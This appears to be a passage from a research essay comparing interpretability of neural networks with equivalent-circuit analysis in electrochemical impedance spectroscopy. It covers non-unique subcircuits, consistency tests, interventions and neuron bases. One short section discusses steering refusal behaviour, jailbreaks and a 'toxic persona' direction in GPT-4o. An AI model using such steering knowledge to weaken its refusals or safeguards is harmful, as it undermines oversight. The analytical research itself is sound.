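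On average, subcircuits from different bands shared from 37% of their combined edges in the largest model to 76% in the smallest. Subcircuits from repeated searches within one band shared hardly more, between 39% and 80%. A researcher who compared only subcircuits from different bands could easily take their differences as evidence of separate mechanisms.

Edges found for only one band also improved accuracy on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for a single band. Accuracy on the other bands rose 81 to 97% as much as it did on that band. In the largest model, it rose by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others.

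To check that the method could detect different mechanisms, they trained small networks on two rules, copying a word from the prompt and using a memorized table. A symbol at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of the networks. Subcircuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their edges, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is a good control, although mechanisms in a large pretrained model may be harder to separate.

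The edges shared by all five conditions are the natural candidate for an invariant, but on their own they kept only 71% of the full subcircuits' accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Edges that appeared in at least three conditions did much better, recovering at least 99% in all but the smallest model. But this majority set is not strictly an invariant, because it can include edges that are missing from one or two conditions, and the subcircuits for those conditions work without them.

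The similarities between the subcircuits are easier to describe in terms of roles. Copying of this kind normally uses heads that attend to the previous word, followed by "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next. Both types were concentrated in the common set, which in the largest model included all 25 heads with the typical induction pattern. This description is less detailed than a list of edges, but it explains how the model copies.

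Chen and colleagues' three-edge chain suggests another kind of invariant. Their searches support the claim that every accurate subcircuit for the whole task contains at least one of the three edges, even if no particular edge is necessary.

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the search as sampling from an "equivalence class" of subcircuits, but whether the subcircuits are equivalent depends on what one compares. In all but the smallest model, two subcircuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93% of prompts. Their average accuracies were between 88 and 96%, so they would agree on about 79 to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. The subcircuits therefore have similar accuracy but may fail on different prompts, as Mahale found for subcircuits in GPT-2.

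Another experiment replaced the model's internal state at the last word with its state on a prompt from a different band. In all but the smallest model, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. But these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was near the end of the network (layer 23 of 24, for example). By then the state may already contain the answer, so swapping it would change the output no matter how the model found that answer.

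The level of description also affects how much the subcircuits seem to share. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in the common set, instead of only the selected edges, the set's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. This may mean that the subcircuits overlap more in their components than in their edges, but the change also restored many connections that no search had selected. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines the same problem for the claim that two training checkpoints share a subcircuit.

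### Same interpretation, without saying which

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets them ask whether two networks work the same way without comparing individual subcircuits or first explaining either network.

Their test makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then measures how well a linear formula can translate the internal activations of one network into those of another. If each network is consistently closer to its own variants than to the other network, the two probably work differently, and the score is 0. If each is closer to the other network as often as to its own variants, the score is 1.

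Sun and Toneva first tested the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting its entries. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also reflects similarities between different algorithms.

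They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier work had reported different subcircuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm.

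Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect the distance between interpretations, d_interp, to the distance between internal activations, d_repr. In condensed form, they are

(d_repr − e)/(L + 1) ≤ d_interp ≤ d_repr + e + 2ω + κ₁ + κ₂.

Here e covers differences between the networks' outputs and errors in the linear description of their activations. L measures how strongly a change in the implementation can affect the activations, and ω is the error from judging implementations by their activations. Each κ measures how much the implementations of one interpretation can differ. The lower bound means that a large enough difference in activations rules out a shared interpretation. Coarse interpretations have very different implementations and therefore a large κ, which makes the upper bound less informative, so similar activations guarantee little.

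How much we can learn about mechanism from a shared interpretation therefore depends on the interpretation's level of detail. All networks with the same behaviour are equivalent if the interpretation describes only inputs and outputs, but hardly any two are equivalent if it specifies every weight. In practice, the researcher sets the level by choosing which components to alter when making the variants.

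Sun and Toneva acknowledge that equivalence alone doesn't identify an interpretation. They hope researchers can explain a small model and apply the explanation to an equivalent large one. But if several explanations fit the small model equally well, showing that the two models are equivalent doesn't help researchers choose among those explanations.

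## Tests that separate explanations with equal fit

Circuits A, B and C have identical impedances, so an analyst can choose between them only with evidence other than the impedance spectrum. Neither chi-squared nor the field's standard consistency test, the Kramers–Kronig relations, can separate them.

### What the Kramers–Kronig relations check

These relations connect the real and imaginary parts of an impedance. They hold for any cell that is linear, causal (it doesn't respond before the signal arrives) and stationary (it doesn't change during the measurement). With x and y as on the Nyquist plot, one of them is

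x(ω) = x(∞) + (2/π) ∫ (u·y(u) − ω·y(ω))/(u² − ω²) du,

where u runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. At ω = 0 this reduces to

x(0) − x(∞) = (2/π) ∫ y(u)/u du.

For a single resistor–capacitor pair, y(u)/u is R²C/(1 + u²R²C²), whose integral is πR/2. The right-hand side is therefore R, the width of the semicircle.

The relations can reveal problems in data that look normal on a Nyquist plot. *Critical consideration on the interpretation of impedance plots* points out that data on a semicircle don't necessarily come from the usual circuit, because they may depend on frequency differently. For example, the formula Z = R/(1 + iω²τ²) traces the same semicircle as a resistor–capacitor pair. But the integral gives R/2 for this formula, while the semicircle is R wide, so no linear, causal and stationary cell could have this impedance.

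In practice, no instrument covers all frequencies. According to *Electrochemical impedance spectroscopy beyond linearity and stationarity* (2023), analysts therefore fit an equivalent circuit to only the real or only the imaginary part of the data and check whether it also reproduces the other part. A long chain of resistor–capacitor pairs suits this test because every such chain satisfies the relations, whatever its elements represent. A good fit shows that some linear, stationary system could have produced the data. It is not evidence that the chain describes the cell, and A, B and C all pass equally well.

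The test is most useful when a fit is poor. Agarwal, Orazem and Garcia-Rubio (1995), in *Application of Measurement Models to Impedance Spectroscopy*, used a measurement model to tell whether the remaining errors came from an inadequate model, from data that violated the relations, or from noise. If the data pass but a one-pair circuit fits badly, the analyst needs a different circuit rather than a new measurement.

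Even as a check on data, the Kramers–Kronig test can miss problems. *When Spectroscopies Speak the Same Language* (2026) recommends it for judging whether the applied signal was small enough for a linear response. However, *Application of the Kramers–Kronig relations to multi-sine electrochemical impedance measurements* reports that lithium battery spectra measured by applying many frequencies at once passed the test even though the battery was nonlinear and changing over time. Simulations confirmed the result.

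Hallemans, Seel-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Multisine electrochemical impedance spectroscopy for Li-ion battery characterisation*, use a more direct check. They also apply many frequencies at once, but use only odd multiples of 20 millihertz and skip some of those. A linear, stationary cell responds only at the applied frequencies, so a signal at any other frequency indicates nonlinearity or drift. In a commercial cell that had rested for four hours, the signal at the other frequencies was little more than noise, with a slight rise at the low end that may have been drift. This check requires the original current and voltage recordings, which most commercial instruments don't provide. Like the Kramers–Kronig test, it can reject a spectrum but cannot distinguish between circuits that fit it.

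### The current–voltage curve

An experimenter can also compare the spectrum with a measurement made without oscillation. According to Harrington and van den Driessche's proof, the total resistance from the spectrum should match the change in voltage divided by the change in steady current.

Comparing the fitted circuit's total resistance with a steady-current measurement can reveal processes too slow to appear in the spectrum. Suppose a cell consists of circuit A in series with a third resistor-capacitor pair, which has a resistance of 1 Ω and a time constant of 1,000 seconds. At 10 millihertz, the third pair adds only about 0.016 Ω to the imaginary part and almost nothing to the real part, so a fit that omits it can look perfect. The fitted circuit has a total resistance of 2 Ω, but the steady measurement gives 3 Ω. The test rules out any circuit with the wrong total, but when there is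 no third pair, it can't distinguish A, B and C, which all total 2 Ω. It is better suited to fuel cells and corroding metals than to batteries, because a steady current keeps changing a battery's charge.

The impedance describes the cell's response around one point on the current–voltage curve, so a measurement at another point can provide new information. Hallemans and colleagues note that measurements around zero current give a charge-transfer resistance that depends only on the exchange current density. The standard equation for electron transfer shows why:

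i = i₀(e^(αfη) − e^(−(1−α)fη)).

Here η is the voltage across the reaction, measured from equilibrium, f is F/RT, and α is the transfer coefficient. The charge-transfer resistance is the reciprocal of the slope,

di/dη = i₀f(αe^(αfη) + (1 − α)e^(−(1−α)fη)).

At zero overpotential (η = 0), the slope of the current-overpotential curve is i₀f, which doesn't depend on the transfer coefficient α. A spectrum measured at zero current therefore can't distinguish two reactions that differ only in α. At room temperature and η = 51 millivolts, the resistance is 65% of its zero-current value if α is 0.5 but 139% if α is 0.3, so the two reactions' resistances differ by a factor of about two. The analyst still has to assume that the Butler-Volmer equation applies and that the fitted resistance belongs to this reaction.

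### Changing one condition at a time

Changing the cell can provide evidence about the circuit's layout. Suppose circuit A is correct and a catalyst halves the resistance of its first pair. Repeating the earlier long division gives the new values in the other two layouts.

| Circuit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 Ω and 1 F; 1 Ω and 2 F | 0.5 Ω and 1 F; 1 Ω and 2 F |
| B | 0.667 F; 1.8 Ω; 0.2 Ω and 8.33 F | 0.667 F; 1 Ω; 0.5 Ω and 3 F |
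| C | 0.667 F; 2 Ω; 18 Ω and 0.0833 F | 0.667 F; 1.5 Ω; 3 Ω and 0.333 F |

All three layouts still fit perfectly, but one element changed in A and three changed in each of the others. If the analyst knows that the catalyst affects only one reaction, this is a reason to prefer A. The preference depends entirely on that knowledge, since the fit is no better than before. If the cell had been built like B and the catalyst had halved only the 1.8 Ω resistor, all four elements of A would have changed.

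Dierickx, Weber and Ivers-Tiffée (2020), in *How the distribution of relaxation times enhances complex equivalent circuit models*, apply this reasoning to fuel cells. In a solid oxide fuel cell, oxygen ions cross a hot ceramic from the cathode to the anode, where they react with hydrogen to form steam. The researchers first check their data using the Kramers–Kronig relations, and in two example spectra the errors stay below 0.5% at all frequencies. They then change one operating condition at a time and see which peaks in the distribution of relaxation times (DRT) respond, because each process in the cell should respond in its own way.

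| Process | Oxygen at the cathode | Hydrogen and steam at the anode | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas diffusion in the cathode | Yes | No | Weakly |
| Oxygen exchange and ion diffusion in the cathode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ion transport through the ceramic | No | No | Yes |
| Gas diffusion in the anode | No | Yes | Weakly |
| Reaction and ion transport in the anode | No | Yes | Yes |

For gas diffusion in the anode, theory also predicts how large the effect should be. The resistance is proportional to

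1/(D₁p₁) + 1/(D₂p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the pressures of hydrogen and steam, and D₁ and D₂ are their diffusion coefficients. If the two coefficients are equal and the total pressure is fixed, reducing the steam from 50% to 5% should make this resistance about five times larger. A peak that stays the same cannot represent this process, however well it fits. This also helps with regularization, since a false peak has no reason to follow the gas composition. Dierickx and colleagues prefer to choose λ this way and warn that automatic rules can give a false sense of security.

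Testing six values of each of four conditions in every combination would take 1,296 spectra, but Dierickx's group needed only about 100 for its model. The group also used chemistry to identify a slow process that appeared as a peak when the fuel contained carbon monoxide. Adding half a part per million of hydrogen sulfide made this peak smaller even though the total impedance rose. General deterioration of the cell would not explain the smaller peak. Sulfur blocks reactions on the anode's nickel surface, so the result supports the group's explanation that one of those reactions, between carbon monoxide and steam, contributes to the peak.

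Changing the operating conditions cannot separate processes that respond to them in the same way. The two peaks in the bottom row of the table both depend on temperature and the anode gases. The group originally modelled them as two resistor–CPE pairs, but later replaced both pairs with a transmission line, a ladder-like circuit that represents ions travelling through the ceramic while the reaction takes place along the way. Varying the temperature or the anode gases cannot show whether the anode has two separate processes or one extended process.

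The transmission line is also ambiguous, because faster reactions can compensate for slower ion transport, so quite different values of the two produce nearly the same Nyquist plot. Dierickx and colleagues therefore used an electron microscope to measure how winding the anode's ceramic paths are and the total length of the lines where ceramic, nickel and gas meet, which is where the reaction occurs. They obtained the reaction's resistance from specially patterned anodes. With these values fixed, one process can no longer compensate for the other. They add that a simpler circuit can always fit a given spectrum with less error, so they give more weight to independent measurements than to the quality of fit.

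### Twelve thousand spectra of lithium metal

Such tests are needed even when there is a large amount of data. Lithium metal reacts with any liquid electrolyte and forms a thin film, the solid electrolyte interphase. In *Electrochemical Impedance Spectroscopy Investigation of the SEI Formed on Lithium Metal Anodes*, Olbrich, Pianta and colleagues (2026) recorded over 12,000 spectra of this film at three salt concentrations and four temperatures, with at least three cells for each combination.

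Olbrich and colleagues first had to eliminate an artifact. Spectra of lithium in coin cells often show two semicircles, which researchers have commonly attributed to separate parts of the film. The group built a cell with metal contacts 8 millimetres wide and compared lithium disks of 4 and 8 millimetres. Only the 4-millimetre disk, which left part of the contact exposed to the electrolyte, produced a second semicircle. This comparison ruled out the common interpretation, which fitting the spectra could not have done.

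They then determined how many parameters the spectra could support. They fitted ratios of polynomials of increasing order and compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty to the misfit for each parameter. They also counted how many parameters had independent effects on the impedance. The result was 14. The usual measure of fit, R², was already above 0.999 for a much smaller model, so an analyst who relied on it would have stopped adding parameters too early. But because equivalent circuits share the same ratio of polynomials, the count limits only the circuit's size, not its layout.

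Olbrich and colleagues chose a circuit with five resistor–capacitor pairs and a diffusion element. The pairs' resistances rose and fell together over time, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9, and their time constants followed similar trends under all conditions. Olbrich and colleagues conclude that the pairs probably reflect a single distributed process rather than five layers, and advise against giving each pair its own physical meaning.

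The time constants can still provide information about the film as a whole. For a uniform layer of thickness l, area A, resistivity ρ and permittivity ε, the resistance is ρl/A and the capacitance is εA/l. The time constant is their product, ρε, which doesn't depend on thickness or area. Resistance therefore increases as the film thickens, but the time constant should change only if the material changes. At the middle concentration, the time constants followed a regular trend from 20 to 40 °C, then fell well below it at 50 °C, which suggested that the film's composition was different at that temperature.

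X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, which identifies the elements near a surface, confirmed this. At the same concentration, films formed at up to 40 °C had about 0.02 fluorine atoms per carbon atom, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 in a film formed at 50 °C. The films also contained more fluorine at the highest concentration, where the impedance had also indicated a change. Because the X-ray results don't depend on any circuit, their agreement with the impedance results is strong evidence that the changes in the time constants reflect chemistry.

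Olbrich and colleagues write that the overall agreement demonstrates the robustness of their fitting approach. That seems right for the trends, but a continuous distribution of time constants would have produced the same trends, so the agreement is not evidence for five pairs. Electron microscopy of a lithium filament found lithium oxide to be the main crystalline material, along with several other compounds, but it didn't link any of them to a particular time constant.

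### Measuring the parts separately

If a sealed box contains two resistors, you can isolate the effect of one by building another box with only that resistor. *Interface diagnostics platform for thin-film solid-state batteries* (Ferrari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to a battery about a micrometre thick, with a silicon anode, a solid electrolyte and a vanadium-oxide cathode. One wafer held 16 complete batteries, along with devices that contained either a single layer or two layers and the interface between them. The same deposition process produced all of them, so the materials should be nearly identical.

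They fitted a circuit to each single layer and used the results as starting values for the two-layer devices, then for the whole battery. The circuit layout follows the known order of the layers. Many circuits could fit the complete battery's spectrum, a single semicircle with a tail, but the fitted values stayed close to those from the simpler devices. For example, the silicon's resistance to ions was 117 kΩ cm² in the battery and about 140 kΩ cm² in the device with only silicon and electrolyte.

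Comparing devices also made it possible to estimate two thicknesses that could not be separated using one spectrum. In the electrolyte-only device, charge builds up where the electrolyte touches copper on one side and aluminium on the other. Ferrari and colleagues could fit only the average thickness of these two charged layers, which was between 7 and 20 nanometres depending on the voltage. From devices in which the electrolyte touched only one of the metals, they obtained at most 5 nanometres for copper and about 30 for aluminium. The average of these values falls within the earlier range.

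Ferrari and colleagues say that their method resolves both the choice of circuit and the assignment of its elements. It rules out circuits that contradict the order of the layers or require very different materials in the battery and the small test devices. But they chose each test device's circuit on physical grounds, and other circuits would fit that device's data equally well. They also let the values adjust during the battery fit, and fitted values may stay near their starting points simply because the data constrain them weakly. Keeping all the values fixed and predicting the complete battery's spectrum would be a more demanding test.

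The evidence is weaker for the aged battery. After 545 charging cycles, the fitted resistance between silicon and electrolyte reached 4 kΩ cm². This resistance had been negligible in the fresh devices, so there was no independent value to compare it with. Electron microscope images showed that the silicon had swollen to more than four times its volume, confirming that the anode side had changed. But Ferrari and colleagues also think the silicon may have lost contact with the copper behind it. The images are compatible with damage at either surface and don't show how much each contributes to the resistance.

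### Random networks as a control

Interpretability researchers need a similar preliminary check, because a method may return a convincing explanation for any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis they used didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so it found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

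The paper proposes running the same interpretability method on the trained network and on copies with random weights. If B random networks are tested and k of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The experiments use probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. One probe classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an early language model. It beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on the random networks only at the middle layers.

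A review's words already reveal a lot about its tone, and much of this information survives processing with random weights, so these results don't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. The random-weight control separates what training added from what was already in the input. In a small Pythia model, a probe predicted the locations of places from their names. The initial word representations alone explained about 45% of the variance, but the trained model's final layers did significantly better than layers with random weights.

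A control using random networks rules out explanations that the method would have produced without any learned mechanism. It cannot distinguish between two explanations that both do better than the random networks. The choice of control matters because randomizing one layer, shuffling the labels and using a partly trained network each test a different claim.

### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also gives a small example of subcircuits that fit equally well. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output Y is A OR B. (These nodes are unrelated to the electrical circuits A and B.) To test a subcircuit, researchers set every node outside it to 0.

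| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tests on ordinary inputs rule out only the empty subcircuit. Selecting the smallest remaining subcircuit doesn't decide between {A} and {B}, because swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged. It also eliminates {A, B}, the only subcircuit that includes both pathways.

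Intervening on single nodes identifies the correct subcircuit. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the subcircuit {B} outputs 0 because it does not include A. This rules out {B}. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. The usual ablation, which sets one node to 0, never changes the full network's output because the other node still carries the signal. A researcher who tried only that could wrongly conclude that neither node matters.

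Testing more inputs would not have helped. Suppose X can be any positive number and Y is the larger of A and B, which matches "or" when A and B are 0 or 1. Then {A} and {B} agree with the network on every input, including those far from the training data.

In small networks trained on XOR, adding noise or replacing an input of 1 with 10 makes subcircuits that otherwise match the full network perfectly differ from it, but these tests may not identify a single best subcircuit. In one such network, one subcircuit was more robust to noise while another did better on the enlarged inputs. Off-distribution inputs can therefore rule out subcircuits that work only near the training data, but they don't eliminate redundant pathways and may rank the remaining subcircuits inconsistently.

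Interventions can also settle some of the disagreements that Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR network. For example, a researcher could set neurons U and V to 0, a state that no input produces, and see whether the output follows "not U" or "V and not U". Each added intervention either rules out more exact explanations or leaves the set unchanged.

The right interventions were obvious in the two-pathway network, but they can be harder to find in a large network, where a backup pathway may be active only in some contexts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the search for suitable interventions as an open problem. Even an explanation that passes many intervention tests may not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to align their two algorithms perfectly with one small network.

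### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can check a method on networks whose mechanism they already know, much as electrochemists test DRT programs on computed spectra. The two-pathway network is one such test, because a search that returns only {A} has missed half of the mechanism. Two larger examples are the networks that Sun and Toneva built from six known algorithms and the networks that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two separate rules. In both cases, the method being tested could distinguish the known mechanisms.

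When the correct explanation of a test network is known, researchers can count a method's errors, which they can't do for an ordinary language model. This test can rule out unreliable methods, but not particular explanations. A method may also pass because the test network is unusually simple, so success on six algorithms for checking lists is only limited evidence that it will work on a model that has learned thousands of overlapping tasks.

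### Networks built to be easier to explain

Gao and colleagues instead changed the network itself. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. On 20 simple Python tasks, the smallest subcircuits that reached a given accuracy were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall ability. In the subcircuit for closing quotation marks, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the subcircuit uses nine of them. A researcher can inspect the other 32 individually, which would be impractical in an ordinary model.

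Gao and colleagues' most persuasive test was a prediction about inputs they had not used to find the subcircuit. The model's task was to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was nested inside another. The subcircuit they found has seven nodes and four edges. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. Another head classifies the list as nested if the average is high.

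For a fixed number of opening brackets, the average gets smaller as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20, so a long nested list should look like a short flat one. Gao and colleagues tested the complete model, and it did fail on longer lists. A subcircuit that counted brackets exactly would not have predicted this failure, even if it had fitted the original examples equally well.

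The prediction does not rule out other subcircuits. Ordinary models of similar ability, whose subcircuits are much larger, also failed on the same long lists. Those models may average in a similar way, but their failure shows that networks with different wiring can make the same mistake. The test therefore supports the algorithm, averaging followed by a threshold, more strongly than it supports the particular seven nodes.

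Sparsity doesn't guarantee a single mechanism either, since Wu and colleagues found different subcircuits for different phrasings even in these models. Sparse models also take a lot of compute to train, and Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To explain existing models, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between the activations of the two. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model could match the ordinary model's activations while computing them differently. Researchers would have to intervene in both models and compare the effects to check whether the computations match.

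## Whether access to a network's internals removes the problem

The comparison with equivalent circuits suggests an argument about neural networks:

1. Several explanations of a network's behaviour meet the criterion by which researchers accept an explanation.
2. The available evidence favours none of them over the others.
3. Therefore, nobody is entitled to call one of them the correct explanation.

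For circuits A, B and C, both premises are true if the impedance spectrum is the only evidence. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that at most one of the explanations can be right. This is reasonable when the circuits are read as descriptions of a cell's physical structure, because a cell has only one structure. For networks, the exhaustive searches by Méloux and colleagues establish premise 1 in small cases, and the searches in GPT-2 make it plausible in larger ones. Premise 2 is more doubtful, because researchers have far more evidence about a network than electrochemists have about a battery.

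### A third wire

An electrochemist measures impedance between two terminals, while an interpretability researcher can read every weight and activation. We can see how much this difference matters by considering an electrochemist with slightly more access.

Circuit A has a middle node, where its two resistor–capacitor pairs meet. Suppose the experimenter opens the box, solders a third wire to that node and connects it to a voltmeter that draws no current. The current still flows between the two outer terminals. With a steady current of 1 ampere, the voltmeter shows 1 volt across each pair. In circuit B, the node between the 1.8 Ω resistor and the inner pair divides the same 2 volts into 1.8 and 0.2. With an alternating current, the first part of the circuit takes a share of the voltage equal to

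(1 + 2s)/(2 + 3s) in A and (1.8 + 3s)/(2 + 3s) in B.

These differ at every frequency, so one extra wire separates two circuits that no two-terminal impedance measurement could.

In a real cell, this job is done by a reference electrode, a third electrode that sits in the electrolyte, carries almost no current and keeps a steady potential, so the experimenter can measure each of the other two against it. If the cell consists of two interfaces, as in A, each measurement shows one pair. If nearly all the impedance comes from a single electrode with the structure of B, it appears in only one of the measurements. But B and C remain indistinguishable in that case, because no wire can reach B's inner node. The point between a charge-transfer resistance and a slower part of the same reaction isn't a place in the cell. Different circuits can also be equivalent when measured at more than two terminals.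 For example, three 1 Ω resistors that meet at a hidden point give the same readings at their free ends as three 3 Ω resistors joined in a triangle.

Researchers can measure a neural network at every node, which settles many questions that a particular method leaves open. In the animal example, the SAE objective selected the wrong dictionary because it depends only on the activations at one place. The weights of the next layer provide further evidence. A neuron there that detects dogs might read the direction d, or it might read (a + d)/√2 and subtract 0.71, the value for other animals. Both versions separate dogs from other animals, but when given d alone, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. A researcher can check which version the network has, so premise 2 is false for questions like this.

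The difficulty returns because an explanation has to be much shorter than the full list of weights and activations, which predicts the output perfectly but which nobody can understand. Someone has to decide what to leave out. Suppose a box contains a known ladder of a thousand resistors and capacitors, and an engineer wants a four-element summary of its impedance. Layouts A, B and C can all provide one with exactly the same error. The engineer can't use the full diagram to choose between them, because none of the four elements is in the box.

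*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends treating explanations as parameters of a statistical model that researchers infer from records of the network's computation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about features. If an autoencoder mixes its internal coordinates by any invertible transformation and undoes the mixing before it rebuilds the activations, its reconstruction error stays the same. A sparsity penalty rules out most of these mixtures because the researcher prefers sparse features, not because the activations contradict them.

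Unlike an analyst with a sealed box, the engineer can calculate exactly what each summary loses. The engineer can also add a criterion, such as requiring the summary to preserve any point through which all the current must pass. Layout A has such a point between its pairs, while in B the outer capacitor carries part of the current around the inner node. The analogy therefore fails for facts about the network itself, which access can settle, but it holds for the choice among short descriptions until somebody specifies what the description is for.

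### What interventions support

Researchers can also set any activation to any value, run the rest of the network and then undo the change. Electrochemists have no intervention as precise. The catalyst in the earlier example supported circuit A only if the analyst already knew that it affected a single reaction, whereas a researcher who overwrites an activation knows exactly what changed.

Joshi and colleagues ask which claims such experiments support. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of associations, interventions and counterfactuals, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

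| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is readable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, and the change will work on new jailbreaks |
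| For one harmful request that the model answered, a certain change would have led to refusal | The change would have worked in this case | The change would work on other requests |

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a component, whereas a doctor cannot both treat a patient and leave that patient untreated. Comparing the two outputs directly tests whether the component was necessary for the original output, given the value that replaced its activation. The caution applies better to claims about concepts. No single activation is "honesty", so a researcher who asks what the model would have written with less of it must first decide which change in the activations counts as less honesty and what else should stay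 fixed.

Establishing uniqueness is a separate task, and Joshi and colleagues write that it requires ruling out alternative pathways within a defined class of mechanisms. Each test takes little compute, but the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small form about 10⁴⁷ subsets. Single ablations can also miss redundant pathways, as they did in the two-pathway network. Even an exhaustive search may confirm that there are several answers, as it did for XOR.

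Steering experiments have the same limit. The "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o gives control over misbehaviour, so Joshi and colleagues would call it a control handle. The claim that the model uses this direction to represent a persona also requires evidence that the direction keeps its role on other kinds of text, and that interventions on it combine with the rest of the computation as the interpretation predicts.

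Published claims often go further than this. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method justified. They graded the claims partly by their verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so some of the gap may come from habits of wording. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for the assumptions behind causal claims. None of the ten papers in their first sample had a section stating them, and a check of 30 papers by two people gave a similar result. The papers usually offered a good faithfulness score or a large ablation effect instead. Lin and Liu object that "validation is not identification". They want researchers to list their assumptions, stress-test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. The ten papers were not a random sample, and authors can discuss assumptions without giving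 them a section, but the recommendation would take little effort to follow.

Interventions weaken the analogy considerably. Researchers can use them to learn reliably what each tested change does and to rule out explanations, but more than one explanation may remain.

### Neurons as given parts

Much of the freedom in SAE features comes from the researcher, who chooses the dictionary size, the sparsity and even the random seed. A network's own neurons involve none of these choices. In many recent language models, neuron k in an MLP has the activation

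zₖ = SiLU(gₖ·h) × (uₖ·h)

and adds zₖwₖ to the activations that later layers read. The lists gₖ, uₖ and wₖ are weights, and SiLU is a fixed curve that is close to zero for strongly negative numbers. Because the curve acts on each neuron separately, a researcher generally cannot mix two neurons, as one can mix the coordinates inside an attention head, without changing what the network computes. The freedom that remains is harmless. One can renumber the neurons, or double uₖ and halve wₖ. In this sense the neurons are a privileged basis, and two laboratories that study them will start with the same parts.

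Researchers turned away from neurons mainly because many of them respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that this is only one possible explanation. If superposition is the cause, the neurons are poor units of analysis, and researchers need a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or something similar to separate the concepts.

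In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence. He found that ordinary improvements to the architecture of the image model InceptionV1 made 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, whereas earlier work had found almost none that were. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". He estimated that about 90% of these poles have one main function, roughly 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

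Cammarata acknowledges how much these percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He regards this as one job that grew. Someone else might count two or three jobs while agreeing with him about every activation. This resembles choosing the threshold in the XOR network, except that here the analyst chooses how broadly to define "job".

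Other work supports the view that neurons are usable units:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace subcircuits.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero for each input, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons predicted whether they would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
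- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

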